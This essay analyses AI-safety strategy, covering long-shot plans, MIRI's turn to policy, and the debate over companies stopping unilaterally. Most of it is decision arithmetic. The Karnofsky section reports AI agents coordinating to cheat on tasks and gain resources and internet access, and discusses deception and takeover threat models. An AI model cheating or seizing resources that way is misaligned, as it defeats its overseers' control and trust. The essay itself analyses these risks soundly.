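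People have the most reason to back an unlikely plan when they think every other plan is nearly hopeless. Seth Herd, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, describes such people in *Seth Herd's Shortform*. They put the chance of doom at about 99%, so they try to stop AI research altogether. They know this will probably fail, but they think everything else is even less likely to work. Herd points out that their estimate is unusual, and that experienced researchers who know the arguments for pessimism well, such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, give much lower ones.

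The result depends heavily on that estimate. If the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D is 1%, a push of 0.1 on the logistic curve raises it by only a tenth of a point, which cuts total risk by 0.06 points at the 60% used above. If a halt has a 5% chance and would reduce the risk to 30%, an equal push towards the halt cuts total risk by 0.34 points, over five times as much. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, with the halt just as unlikely, the push within Plan D does nearly eight times as much good as the push towards Plan A. The pessimist and Greenblatt could therefore agree completely about what governments will do and still be right, by their own estimates, to work on different plans.

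AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people apply a double standard to difficult plans. Alignment researchers respond to an enormous technical problem with enthusiasm for an enormous effort, but they treat the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. Anyone who rejects a pause because it has only a 5% chance of working should also ask how likely alignment research is to solve its problem completely. If that chance is also low, and she supports the research because partial progress helps, she should count partial progress towards a slowdown in the same way.

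### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected-value arguments for long shots are weakest when the probabilities are tiny. Forecasters can check whether events they called 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. But nobody has enough past cases to tell a political campaign with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success from one with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, although the first has a hundred times the expected value for the same payoff.

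Choosing the plan with the highest estimate makes the error worse. Suppose a hundred plans each have a 1% chance of success, and analysts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. The plan that looks best is then probably one the analysts overrated, perhaps tenfold. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Karnofsky himself recommended a partial remedy in 2011, which is to move estimates towards what is typical of similar projects, and to move them further when the evidence is weaker.

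This can matter for Plan A even though a 5% chance of a pause is not tiny, because the decision depends on how much one more person or donation would change that chance, and the change may well be tiny. A campaigner may reasonably think that a pause is between 3% and 20% likely, yet be unable to tell whether she would add a hundredth of a percentage point or a ten-thousandth. It is more reliable to estimate the effect of a large group and divide by its size. For example, if she thinks that a hundred campaigners together could add two percentage points, the average is 0.02 percentage points each. She should then adjust this for whether the next person would add more or less than the average.

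The other common objection is that large enough stakes can justify anything. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. In the same way, someone who counts all the people who might ever live could claim that a plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction outweighs every ordinary good cause.

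Ignoring small probabilities also has problems. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows why no simple rule avoids them. Suppose someone has a guaranteed benefit and is offered a series of trades. Each trade makes the benefit ten times larger but cuts its probability by 1% of its current level, which seems a good trade. After a thousand trades, the chance of receiving the benefit is about one in 23,000, and the benefit is 10^1000 times the original. Someone who accepts every trade and compares options consistently must prefer this gamble to the guaranteed benefit. To avoid this, she must either refuse an enormous gain at some point because of a very small extra risk, or hold that each option is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

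The dispute over AI plans mostly does not depend on how much is at stake. In Greenblatt's example, the campaign and the safety team both try to prevent the same catastrophe, so the comparison is 0.38 points against 0.6 whether that catastrophe would cost eight billion lives or trillions. The size of the stakes matters more when a donor is choosing between AI safety and another strong cause, such as malaria prevention.

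### Why a community divides its effort

Even if one plan came out ahead in these calculations, it would usually be a mistake for everyone to work on it, because each person who joins adds less than the one before. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising problems, and later ones have to choose from what is left.

People often assume that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good, which makes the value of the next person in a field inversely proportional to the number already there. Suppose 500 people can work on either company safety or a slowdown, and that with equal numbers in each, the next person would do 1.5 times as much good in company safety. The best division is then 300 to 200, because moving anyone would gain nothing. If the actual division is 450 to 50, the next person does six times as much good working on the slowdown, even though company safety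 should have the larger share. So two people who agree about which field matters more can still disagree about which one a newcomer should join, if they have different estimates of how many people already work in each.

People's abilities also differ. Take the lawyer and the engineer from the treaty campaign, and suppose the campaign and the company each have one vacancy. The table shows how much good each person would do in a year, in arbitrary units.

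| | At the campaign | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 9 | 2 |
| Engineer | 12 | 10 |

The engineer would do more good at the campaign (12) than at the company (10), and more at the campaign than the lawyer would (9). But if he takes the campaign job, the lawyer is left with the company job, where she can do little, and their total is 12 + 2 = 14. If he goes to the company and she takes the campaign job, the total is 10 + 9 = 19. Economists call this comparative advantage. He should maximise their total rather than his own result.

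One person generally does better to specialise, since it takes years to learn to draft treaties or to study the internal workings of AI models, but a community can have both kinds of specialist. It also benefits from having plans that fail for different reasons. If two plans each have a 30% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 30%. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for several plans that cover the ways the others could go wrong, and that companies should publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. A second plan that works only when AI progress is slow adds little to a first plan with the same limitation, even if both look good separately.

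Some useful work also doesn't depend on a single overall plan. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful but successful AI companies, and information security. It argues that any of these can improve the odds, so people can work on one without waiting for the rest. It also says that standards and information security get little attention from people worried about extinction, which would make an extra person working on either more valuable.

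Other kinds of work depend on each other more closely. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a new system is, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. A government that can stop a training run gains little if nobody can tell it which runs are dangerous. When one of the three is far behind, it may deserve most of the new effort, even if another would matter more in a balanced field.

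The best division of effort between plans changes as their chances change. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, says that until about 2023 people in AI safety generally thought a global pause had little chance, and prepared for a continuing race. He thinks they were right to move more resources towards a pause after ChatGPT drew the public's attention, but that some have since gone so far that they give up good chances of managing the race well for tiny gains in the chance of a pause. He favors working as hard as possible for the pause while keeping the alternative ready.

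Dividing effort has drawbacks too. Herd's shortform notes that when people who worry about AI risk tell the public different things, much of their communication cancels out. Ten advocates who give a minister ten different recommendations may achieve less than two who agree, whereas researchers can study different approaches without getting in each other's way.

### Herd and cousin_it on splitting the effort

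In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (28 November 2026), Herd and the pseudonymous LessWrong user cousin_it discuss how to divide money and effort between the two. They note that both already receive substantial amounts, so they ask whether the present division is right. Each wrote a statement in private and revised it in response to the other's, until both were ready to stop. Their previous debate, held in the same way, had not brought their views closer, but this time each convinced the other on many points and their positions "converged a lot".

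Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) gives the fullest short account of the debate, but it is a satirical summary written by an AI model, so its details may be wrong. By its account, one author argued that campaigning for a slowdown is undervalued and should get more money at the margin, and mentioned Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without working on car technology. The other replied that the choice depends on the particular project, and provided simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers' own estimates. They concluded that both alignment work and campaigning for a slowdown have a place, and called for better models to choose between them.

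The comparison with Nader supports campaigning only up to a point. Car makers already knew how to fit seat belts, and the law mainly had to make them do it. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so a law could delay its development but could not require a known solution. Campaigning and research would therefore need each other more than they did with cars. There is a stronger case for judging projects individually, because a badly run campaign and a well-run one may differ far more than the average campaign differs from the average research project. A ranking of the two fields would hide this.

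Barlark also reports that the second statement gives top priority to finding out whether alignment results on today's AI systems predict anything about superhuman ones. The earlier example shows why that could be worth knowing. The safety team's gain of 0.6 points assumed that its work would still be effective on the systems that matter. If there is only a 50% chance of this, the expected gain falls to 0.3 points, and the campaign becomes the better choice at 0.38 on Greenblatt's 2025 figures. If researchers could find out first, they would choose the safety team and gain 0.6 points if its work carries over, and otherwise choose the campaign and gain 0.38. The average is 0.49 points, so finding out would be worth about 0.11 points compared with choosing the campaign without knowing.

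## Plans that count on unlikely conditions

Someone who thinks nearly every plan will fail may start to assume the conditions her own plan needs. Suppose a researcher has a five-year project for making AI systems safe, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that dangerous systems are more than five years away. She might say that if they arrive sooner, everyone dies whatever she does, so she should plan as if she has five years. The general form of this reasoning is "we only survive if X, so plan as if X".

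The reasoning is valid if its premise is literally true. The chance of survival has two parts:

P(survival) = P(X) × P(survival | X) + P(not X) × P(survival | not X)

If nobody can survive without X, worlds without X add nothing to the total chance of survival, whatever anyone does. The researcher can then raise that total only by making X more likely or by improving the odds of survival when X holds. She gives up no chance of survival by ignoring the other worlds, and she can ignore them while still believing X is only 10% likely.

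Usually, though, people have evidence for the weaker premise that *their own plan* fails without X. In the researcher's case, a cruder safeguard might be ready in two years, or governments might halt development in three. The second part of the sum is then above zero, and her project does not increase it in the 90% of cases where dangerous systems come early.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against planning as if unlikely conditions will hold in a LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem, and suggested that people try to help it die with slightly more dignity. An imagined questioner in the post proposes acting as if a clever scheme will work, even though it almost certainly won't, because everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't.

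Yudkowsky's main reply is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, so they assume that it is false too. Each step seems as reasonable as the last, and few people keep count. After several steps, they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. He says that if there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

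He also thinks these planners misjudge where hope would come from. He expects any rescue to come from a "miracle", meaning that he is wrong about the problem in some way that makes it easier than he thinks. Nobody can predict what the miracle will be. The people able to use it will be those who kept working on the situation as it really was, and so had the skills and resources ready. Someone who has bet on one particular miracle will probably be unprepared to use a different one.

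Yudkowsky also argues that these schemes take resources away from better work, and that they are often harmful because their inventors have learned to dismiss every criticism with "otherwise we're all doomed". Finally, he argues that they are less likely to work than they look, and that if a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40% chance, its real chance is zero. This last argument is the weakest, because he offers no record of past schemes to support it and applying it would rule out many plans worth trying.

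The date and title led many readers to wonder how much of the post was serious. Three years later, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, still called it "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had addressed the question in a comment that Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares endorsed. He said that two parts were jokes: the title, which presented a way of staying motivated as an organisational strategy, and the answer to the last question, which pretends that everything before it was a joke. He said the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, though some phrases, such as "0%", were loose. He added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share this outlook. In a survey he had run a year earlier, three of the five MIRI researchers who responded put the chance of a very bad outcome at 70% or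 lower.

### Dignity as a unit of measurement

Yudkowsky defines dignity as an improvement in humanity's log-odds of survival, the scale on which the logistic success curve is a straight line. A project that doubles the odds contributes one bit. One bit would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2%, a gain that is hard to care about, but ten bits would raise it to about 50%. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but expects only a handful of projects to contribute anything.

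Measuring the chance of survival in log-odds instead of probability changes how the difference between two projects feels, but not which one ranks higher, since the project with the higher probability also has the higher log-odds. One reader defended log-odds because of this change in feeling. He argued that when every plan appears to leave the chance at zero, people cannot rank plans by asking which is most likely to save the world, but they may still be able to tell which is the saner response to the problem. He compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

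Measuring progress in bits of log-odds can mislead when a plan depends on an unlikely condition. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. Plan A raises it to 2%, a gain of about one bit. Plan B raises it to 50% if a condition with a 10% probability holds, and otherwise leaves it at 1%. Someone who averages the bits will credit Plan B with 10% of 6.6 bits, or about 0.7, and choose Plan A. But Plan B gives an overall survival chance of 5.9%, nearly three times Plan A's 2%. Working out the overall probability first, and converting it to log-odds only afterwards, if at all, avoids this error.

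A bit raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest. Yudkowsky applied this to his own effort. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that by the time of writing he was trying a little less hard.

### Playing to your outs

Many readers found the post demoralising. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's aim of raising the log-odds but wants a different attitude. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which draws could still let her win, whether she gets a card she needs or her opponent fails to get one. These are her outs. She should then play so as to win if one of them happens, even though it probably won't, because trying to limit her losses usually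 just means losing more slowly.

Ladish thinks this is Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name, since "dying with dignity" reminds most people of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. The player knows she loses in most of the ways the game could go, but she keeps playing carefully.

The phrase may invite people to assume what Yudkowsky calls comfortable improbabilities, a risk Ladish admits. He distinguishes these from things that *have to* work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and considers it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably not come together in time. For example, if every route to safety requires some way to detect deception in AI systems, a researcher who works on detection is not assuming a comfortable improbability.

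This distinction is right because it separates the valid form of "we only survive if X" from the invalid one. But it is hard to apply, because people can be wrong about what is necessary. Suppose someone names four necessary conditions and has an 80% chance of being right about each. If her errors are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four are necessary, so she has probably overlooked some way of surviving without one of them.

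Several readers on LessWrong doubted that the phrase would guide anyone's actions well. Nobody can list the ways humanity might survive an AI catastrophe as a card player can list the cards in her deck, so people would play to the outs they happened to think of and might ruin others without noticing. One reader pointed out that the situation might be less bad than it looks, an out that desperate moves could waste. Another expected that a hundred people following the advice without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. A third noted that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one.

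Ladish replied that he knew of no outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one. He was more worried about people not looking for good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But in replying this way, Ladish concedes much of the criticism. Without a known out, "play to your outs" amounts to looking for plans and doing work that would be useful under many of them, which Yudkowsky also recommends.

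### How conditions multiply

A simple calculation illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint about repeated assumptions. Suppose one plan needs a single condition that is 10% likely, and would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points if the condition held. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. A second plan needs three independent conditions, each 30% likely, and would raise the chance of survival by 20 points if all three held. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so the expected gain is 0.027 × 20 = 0.54 points. The plans are about equally good, even though the second would help four times as much if it worked and each of its conditions is three times as likely. A fourth such condition would reduce the second plan's expected gain to 0.16 points.

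A planner who has stopped counting her assumptions compares only the payoffs, five points against 20, and thinks the second plan is four times as good. Small errors in her probability estimates also compound. If she believes each condition is 40% likely when it is really 30%, she will overrate the three-condition plan by a factor of 2.4 and the four-condition plan by a factor of 3.2.

These figures are right only if the conditions are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the three conditions are that the United States proposes a pause, China accepts, and the companies comply. A serious AI accident would make all three more likely. Say the chance of an accident is 25%, and each condition is 80% likely after one and about 13% likely otherwise. Each is still 30% likely overall, but all three are more likely to be met together, so the expected gain rises to 2.6 points. A fourth condition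 of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.1.

One condition can also make another less likely. A plan might need AI progress to be slow enough to leave time for a treaty and alarming enough to make governments want one. If each is 30% likely overall, but alarm is only 10% likely when progress is slow, the chance of both is 3%, rather than the 9% it would be if they were independent.

| What the plan needs | Chance that everything holds | Gain if it does | Expected gain |
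|---|---|---|---|
| One condition at 10% | 10% | 5 points | 0.50 points |
| Three at 30%, independent | 2.7% | 20 points | 0.54 points |
| Four at 30%, independent | 0.8% | 20 points | 0.16 points |
| Three at 30%, all helped by an accident | 13% | 20 points | 2.6 points |
| Four at 30%, all helped by an accident | 10% | 20 points | 2.1 points |
| Three at 30%, two of them in conflict | 0.9% | 20 points | 0.18 points |

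A planner should therefore ask what could make all her conditions come true at once. If the answer is an accident, her plan is for the world after an accident, and she can prepare for that. She also needs evidence that an accident would have the effect she expects. Yudkowsky denies that people suddenly become more reasonable when frightened. Researchers are still studying the question. In August 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* described a framework for predicting whether society will respond to such "warning shots".

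### When an unlikely world deserves a plan

It can still be right to prepare for an unlikely event, partly because a person's work may make much more difference if that event happens. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a government will order every AI company to stop training within a week. A small team could write the procedure in advance, including which computers to shut down first and how inspectors would confirm the shutdown. If having the procedure would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points in the event of an order, writing it adds 0.5 points overall. The same team might add only 0.2 points by joining a large research programme that is useful with or without an order.

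The procedure also does almost no harm if the order never comes, beyond a few weeks of lost work. By contrast, suppose an AI company's managers decide that humanity survives only if the most careful company builds superintelligence first, and speed up because they consider themselves the most careful. If they have a 10% chance of being right, and speeding up would then add five points, the benefit is again 0.5 points. But in the other 90% of cases, they have left everyone less time for safety work. If the loss in those cases is more than 0.56 points, the plan does more harm than good. For the four-condition plan, a loss of only 0.17 points if its conditions fail is enough to cancel a 20-point gain if they hold.

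A plan that requires other people to make sacrifices, break promises or accept new dangers, on the grounds that nothing else can work, needs much stronger evidence than a plan that might only waste its planners' time.

### Karnofsky's denial that only long shots remain

Yudkowsky and Ladish start from the claim that humanity is very likely doomed. Holden Karnofsky rejects that claim in *Success without dignity* (2023), giving humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent one never grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

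Karnofsky describes how this could happen in two stages. First, developers build AI systems of roughly human ability, and making them safe turns out to be fairly easy. Training on human writing might give the systems an ordinary understanding of what their supervisors want, and they might not be capable enough to gain from deceiving anyone. Simple precautions could help, such as training some AI systems to look for dangers in others. Second, safe systems come to outnumber unsafe ones. People use the safe systems to find a lasting solution to alignment, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or fix so many security flaws that even very capable systems can be contained.

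Karnofsky acknowledges three objections. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone can use the safe systems, even human-level systems might tend to develop ambitious aims of their own, and a few unsafe systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. He considers each less than 50% likely, but together they could still make the plan unlikely to succeed, because the probabilities multiply as they do for long shots. If each objection has an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would make the plan fail, there is a 22% chance that all three are wrong, which is consistent with his figure of more than 10%.

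Some later evidence counts against Karnofsky's view. He was reassured that developers in 2023 trained their best models mainly on text and used very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results and can teach it to cheat. He guessed that this would change, and it did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. But people found out and survived, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that society will handle AI badly without necessarily being destroyed by it. If anything, he has become more hopeful. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if developers stay reckless, though he thought they were taking far more risk than they should.

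Karnofsky says that if survival needs a miracle, almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting brilliant people who might produce one. If it doesn't, he says, ordinary improvements in security, standards, monitoring and communication raise the odds. He suspects that some researchers favour the first view partly because it excuses them from dealing with publicity and politics. On the figures above, work that adds one point in every world is twice as good as the plan with a single 10% condition, but a person who believes that every world without that condition is lost will count only a tenth of that point.

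### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has redirected its effort several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI quickly, believing that a more intelligent system would be more moral. He decided that this belief was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Outsiders were criticising its approach by 2012, but it continued its technical research and began a new, engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares reported that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

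The largest change came after three years of looking for alternatives. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments.

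Bourgon gave evidence for both judgements. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which suggested that less time was left. The public and politicians had responded better than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

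Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like MIRI's new plan seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. The plan requires governments to agree to a halt, enforce it, and maintain it long enough to make later AI development safe. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds onto computers, and leave alignment to their smarter successors. Each added condition should make a planner more doubtful, by the arithmetic above.

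However, MIRI stated the low odds openly, and part of the plan is useful even if the later steps fail. If governments were not ready for a moratorium, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. A government could use this after an accident or to enforce a much shorter pause, even if it did not expect human enhancement to work.

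MIRI also kept some technical alignment research and added research to support its policy work. A dissenting footnote in its announcement argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Outside readers mostly welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical work. Another wondered whether staff hired as researchers could do a job that needs quite different skills.

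MIRI has since produced a lot of public work. Its technical governance team published the draft treaty in November 2025, two months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller. A congressman held up the book in the House of Representatives the following January. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily news service and lists an article in *The Hill* calling for a halt, a panel debate that included Soares, and six new governance papers. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a film intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), rcc objected that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so the film would mostly persuade viewers that extinction is bad.

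It is harder to tell whether the change was right. The political climate has moved in the direction MIRI hoped for, and MIRI cites calls for a slowdown from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees. But it attributes the new attention partly to a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, which would have frightened people without MIRI's work. No government has agreed to a halt, and in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat. MIRI's past work is also a poor guide to what it will achieve next. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it told a potential donor that its next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, and that the book was the only real evidence of how well it could do unfamiliar work.

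## When pursuing the best plan weakens the fallback

When MIRI turned to campaigning for a halt, it kept some of its technical research, which could still be useful if governments refused. Other choices directly damage the fallback plan. Suppose the AI company that takes safety most seriously closes down to draw attention to the danger. Closing was worth it if governments respond with a worldwide pause, but otherwise the race continues without the company most likely to be careful.

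Even if everyone should stop, it doesn't follow that each company should stop on its own. A theorem in economics and a puzzle in philosophy both show why.

### The theory of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered economies in which the best outcome requires several conditions at once, such as competition in every industry and prices that reflect every cost. They showed that if an economy can't meet one condition, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy and may even leave people worse off than before.

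A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose only one firm makes paint. Each ton costs 20 to make and does 50 worth of damage to a river. Customers would buy 100 tons if paint were free, and they buy one ton less each time the price rises by 1. The firm ignores the damage to the river and makes the most profit by selling 40 tons at a price of 60. A government could break up the monopoly, tax the pollution at 50 per ton, or do both. The table shows the value of the paint to customers, minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river.

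| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 400 (40 tons) | 338 (15 tons) |
| Competing firms | −800 (80 tons) | 450 (30 tons) |

Passing the tax and breaking up the monopoly together is best. But if the government can't pass the tax, breaking up the monopoly is a disaster, because competing firms sell twice as much paint and poison the river. The tax alone also makes things slightly worse. Counting the damage to the river, the best amount of paint to sell is 30 tons. The monopoly's high price already keeps sales fairly close to that, at 40 tons, and the tax cuts them to 15, which is further from the best amount.

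A worldwide pause is like making both reforms, and one company stopping alone is like making only one. Stopping alone might help by slowing the race, or do harm by handing the lead to a less careful company. The theorem doesn't show which. Lipsey and Lancaster stressed that no general rule ranks situations in which only some conditions hold, so someone has to work out each case. The claim that every company should stop therefore doesn't imply that one company should stop alone, but it doesn't give that company a reason to continue either.

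### Professor Procrastinate

Estlund used the example of Professor Procrastinate to separate what a society ought to do from what it should attempt. The example comes from *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor asks the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone else, who will write a decent review but not as good as the one he could write. Should he accept?

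Jackson and Pargetter deny that he ought to accept. Their view, actualism, compares what would actually happen under each choice. If he accepts, there will be no review, and if he declines, there will be a decent one. Yet they also think he ought to accept *and* write, since nothing he could do would be better. So on their view, he can be required to do two things together without being required to do the first. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course he could take.

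The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. It frees the professor from a duty because he is lazy, much as Bill tried to use his selfishness to excuse his dumping. Actualism can even seem to justify a serious wrong if the person would otherwise do something worse. The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice may bring about the worst result, as when the professor accepts, as possibilism says he should, and then nobody reviews the book.

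Sometimes he can avoid the problem by changing what he would do. For example, he might be able to give the editor a deposit that he loses if the review is late. If that would make him write it, even an actualist would tell him to accept the request.

A company that stops alone differs from the professor because its plan would fail through other people's choices. Possibilists say people shouldn't use their own future failings as an excuse, but a possibilist can still agree that the company should consider whether its rivals will keep going.

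The puzzle fits better if the company plans to race now and stop later. Its best course might be to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. But if it would not stop when the time came, an actualist would advise it not to race.

### Alexander's argument against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, which appeared on LessWrong at the start of November 2026, argues that too many people worried about AI now want companies to stop whatever their rivals do. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the full definition, which has three parts:

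- AI companies that take alignment seriously have a moral duty to stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He does support campaigns for a global pause.

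Alexander sorts all safety plans into two groups. His Plan A covers every plan that aims for a global pause, including the AI Futures Project's Plan A and a stricter shutdown like MIRI's. His Plan C covers everything else and is the fallback if governments do not agree to a pause. Both groups are much broader than Greenblatt's plans with the same letters, and Alexander's Plan C includes most of Greenblatt's Plans B to E.

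His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on how well the fallback goes.
3. The fallback will go better if the leading companies have managers and staff who take alignment seriously.
4. If those companies close and those people resign, others who care less will take their place.
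5. So people should work for a pause while keeping the fallback as strong as they can, and SURA gives up too much of the fallback.

Alexander also thinks SURA would make a pause less likely. To him, SURA makes sense only for someone who accepts some combination of other claims: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under the fallback; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help to win a pause. Mowshowitz replies that there could be further reasons for SURA, so refuting all of these claims would not rule it out.

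The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander and explains why the fallback needs careful companies in the lead. A company can afford to monitor training more closely and delay when something looks risky only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, Decker expects the companies behind to catch up and everyone to take bigger risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right about that, a leader that paused for a month now would have years to regain its lead, so his argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

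### When stopping is worth the damage

The total chance of survival is again an average, here of the chance with a pause and the chance under the fallback, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

Suppose a pause is 10% likely, and the chance of survival is 93% with a pause and 60% under the fallback. If the careful companies stop, the chance of a pause rises to 13%, but the chance of survival under the fallback falls to 55%. The 93% matches Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 7% takeover risk under his Plan A, and the other numbers are invented.

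- Without stopping: 0.10 × 93% + 0.90 × 60% = 63%
- With stopping: 0.13 × 93% + 0.87 × 55% = 60%

Stopping raises the chance of a pause by three percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a third, but still reduces the chance of survival. To break even, it would have to raise the chance of a pause by about 12 points.

Now suppose the chance of survival under the fallback is only 5%, and stopping lowers it to 4.6%, again a relative cut of about 8%.

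- Without stopping: 0.10 × 93% + 0.90 × 5% = 14%
- With stopping: 0.13 × 93% + 0.87 × 4.6% = 16%

Stopping is now the better choice because the fallback is much weaker to begin with, so the same proportional damage takes much less away from it. The effect on the chance of a pause is unchanged. The table repeats the calculation for two more starting points.

| Survival under the fallback | After stopping | Total without stopping | Total with stopping |
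|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.6% | 81% | 76% |
| 60% | 55% | 63% | 60% |
| 30% | 27.6% | 36% | 36% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 14% | 16% |

With these effects, the two choices are equally good when survival under the fallback is about 28%. Informed estimates fall on both sides of this. For the case where a leading company slows for only a few months, Greenblatt's estimate of a 20% takeover risk corresponds to the top row, and Kokotajlo and Larsen's estimate of 70% to the 30% row, where stopping makes almost no difference. Someone who thinks humanity is 99% likely to be doomed without a pause is below the bottom row and should clearly favour stopping.

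Much of the dispute over SURA therefore turns on how likely people are to survive if no pause comes.

The calculation assumes that stopping helps the pause and harms the fallback. Stopping is worse in every row if Alexander is right that SURA also makes a pause less likely, and better in every row if stopping does not harm the fallback.

### The next resignation

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and that much of humanity's chance lies in the fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees mainly about how much stopping would damage the fallback. He agrees that it would suffer if every careful company closed and every worried employee left. But the actual decisions are whether one researcher should resign or one company should stop for a time, and he thinks it is unclear whether these would harm the fallback at all. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help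 it overall.

He has a good point about scale, because the first resignations may have different effects from later ones. When a well-known researcher leaves with a public warning, newspapers report it, and her deputy can often take over her work. If forty colleagues follow, the last few will get little attention, but the company may have nobody left who can run its safety tests.

The benefit needed again depends on the fallback. When survival under the fallback is 60%, raising the chance of a pause by one point adds 0.33 points to total survival, while lowering survival under the fallback by one point subtracts 0.9. A resignation is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by at least 2.7 times as many points as it lowers survival under the fallback. When survival under the fallback is 5%, the increase only has to be about as large as the decrease.

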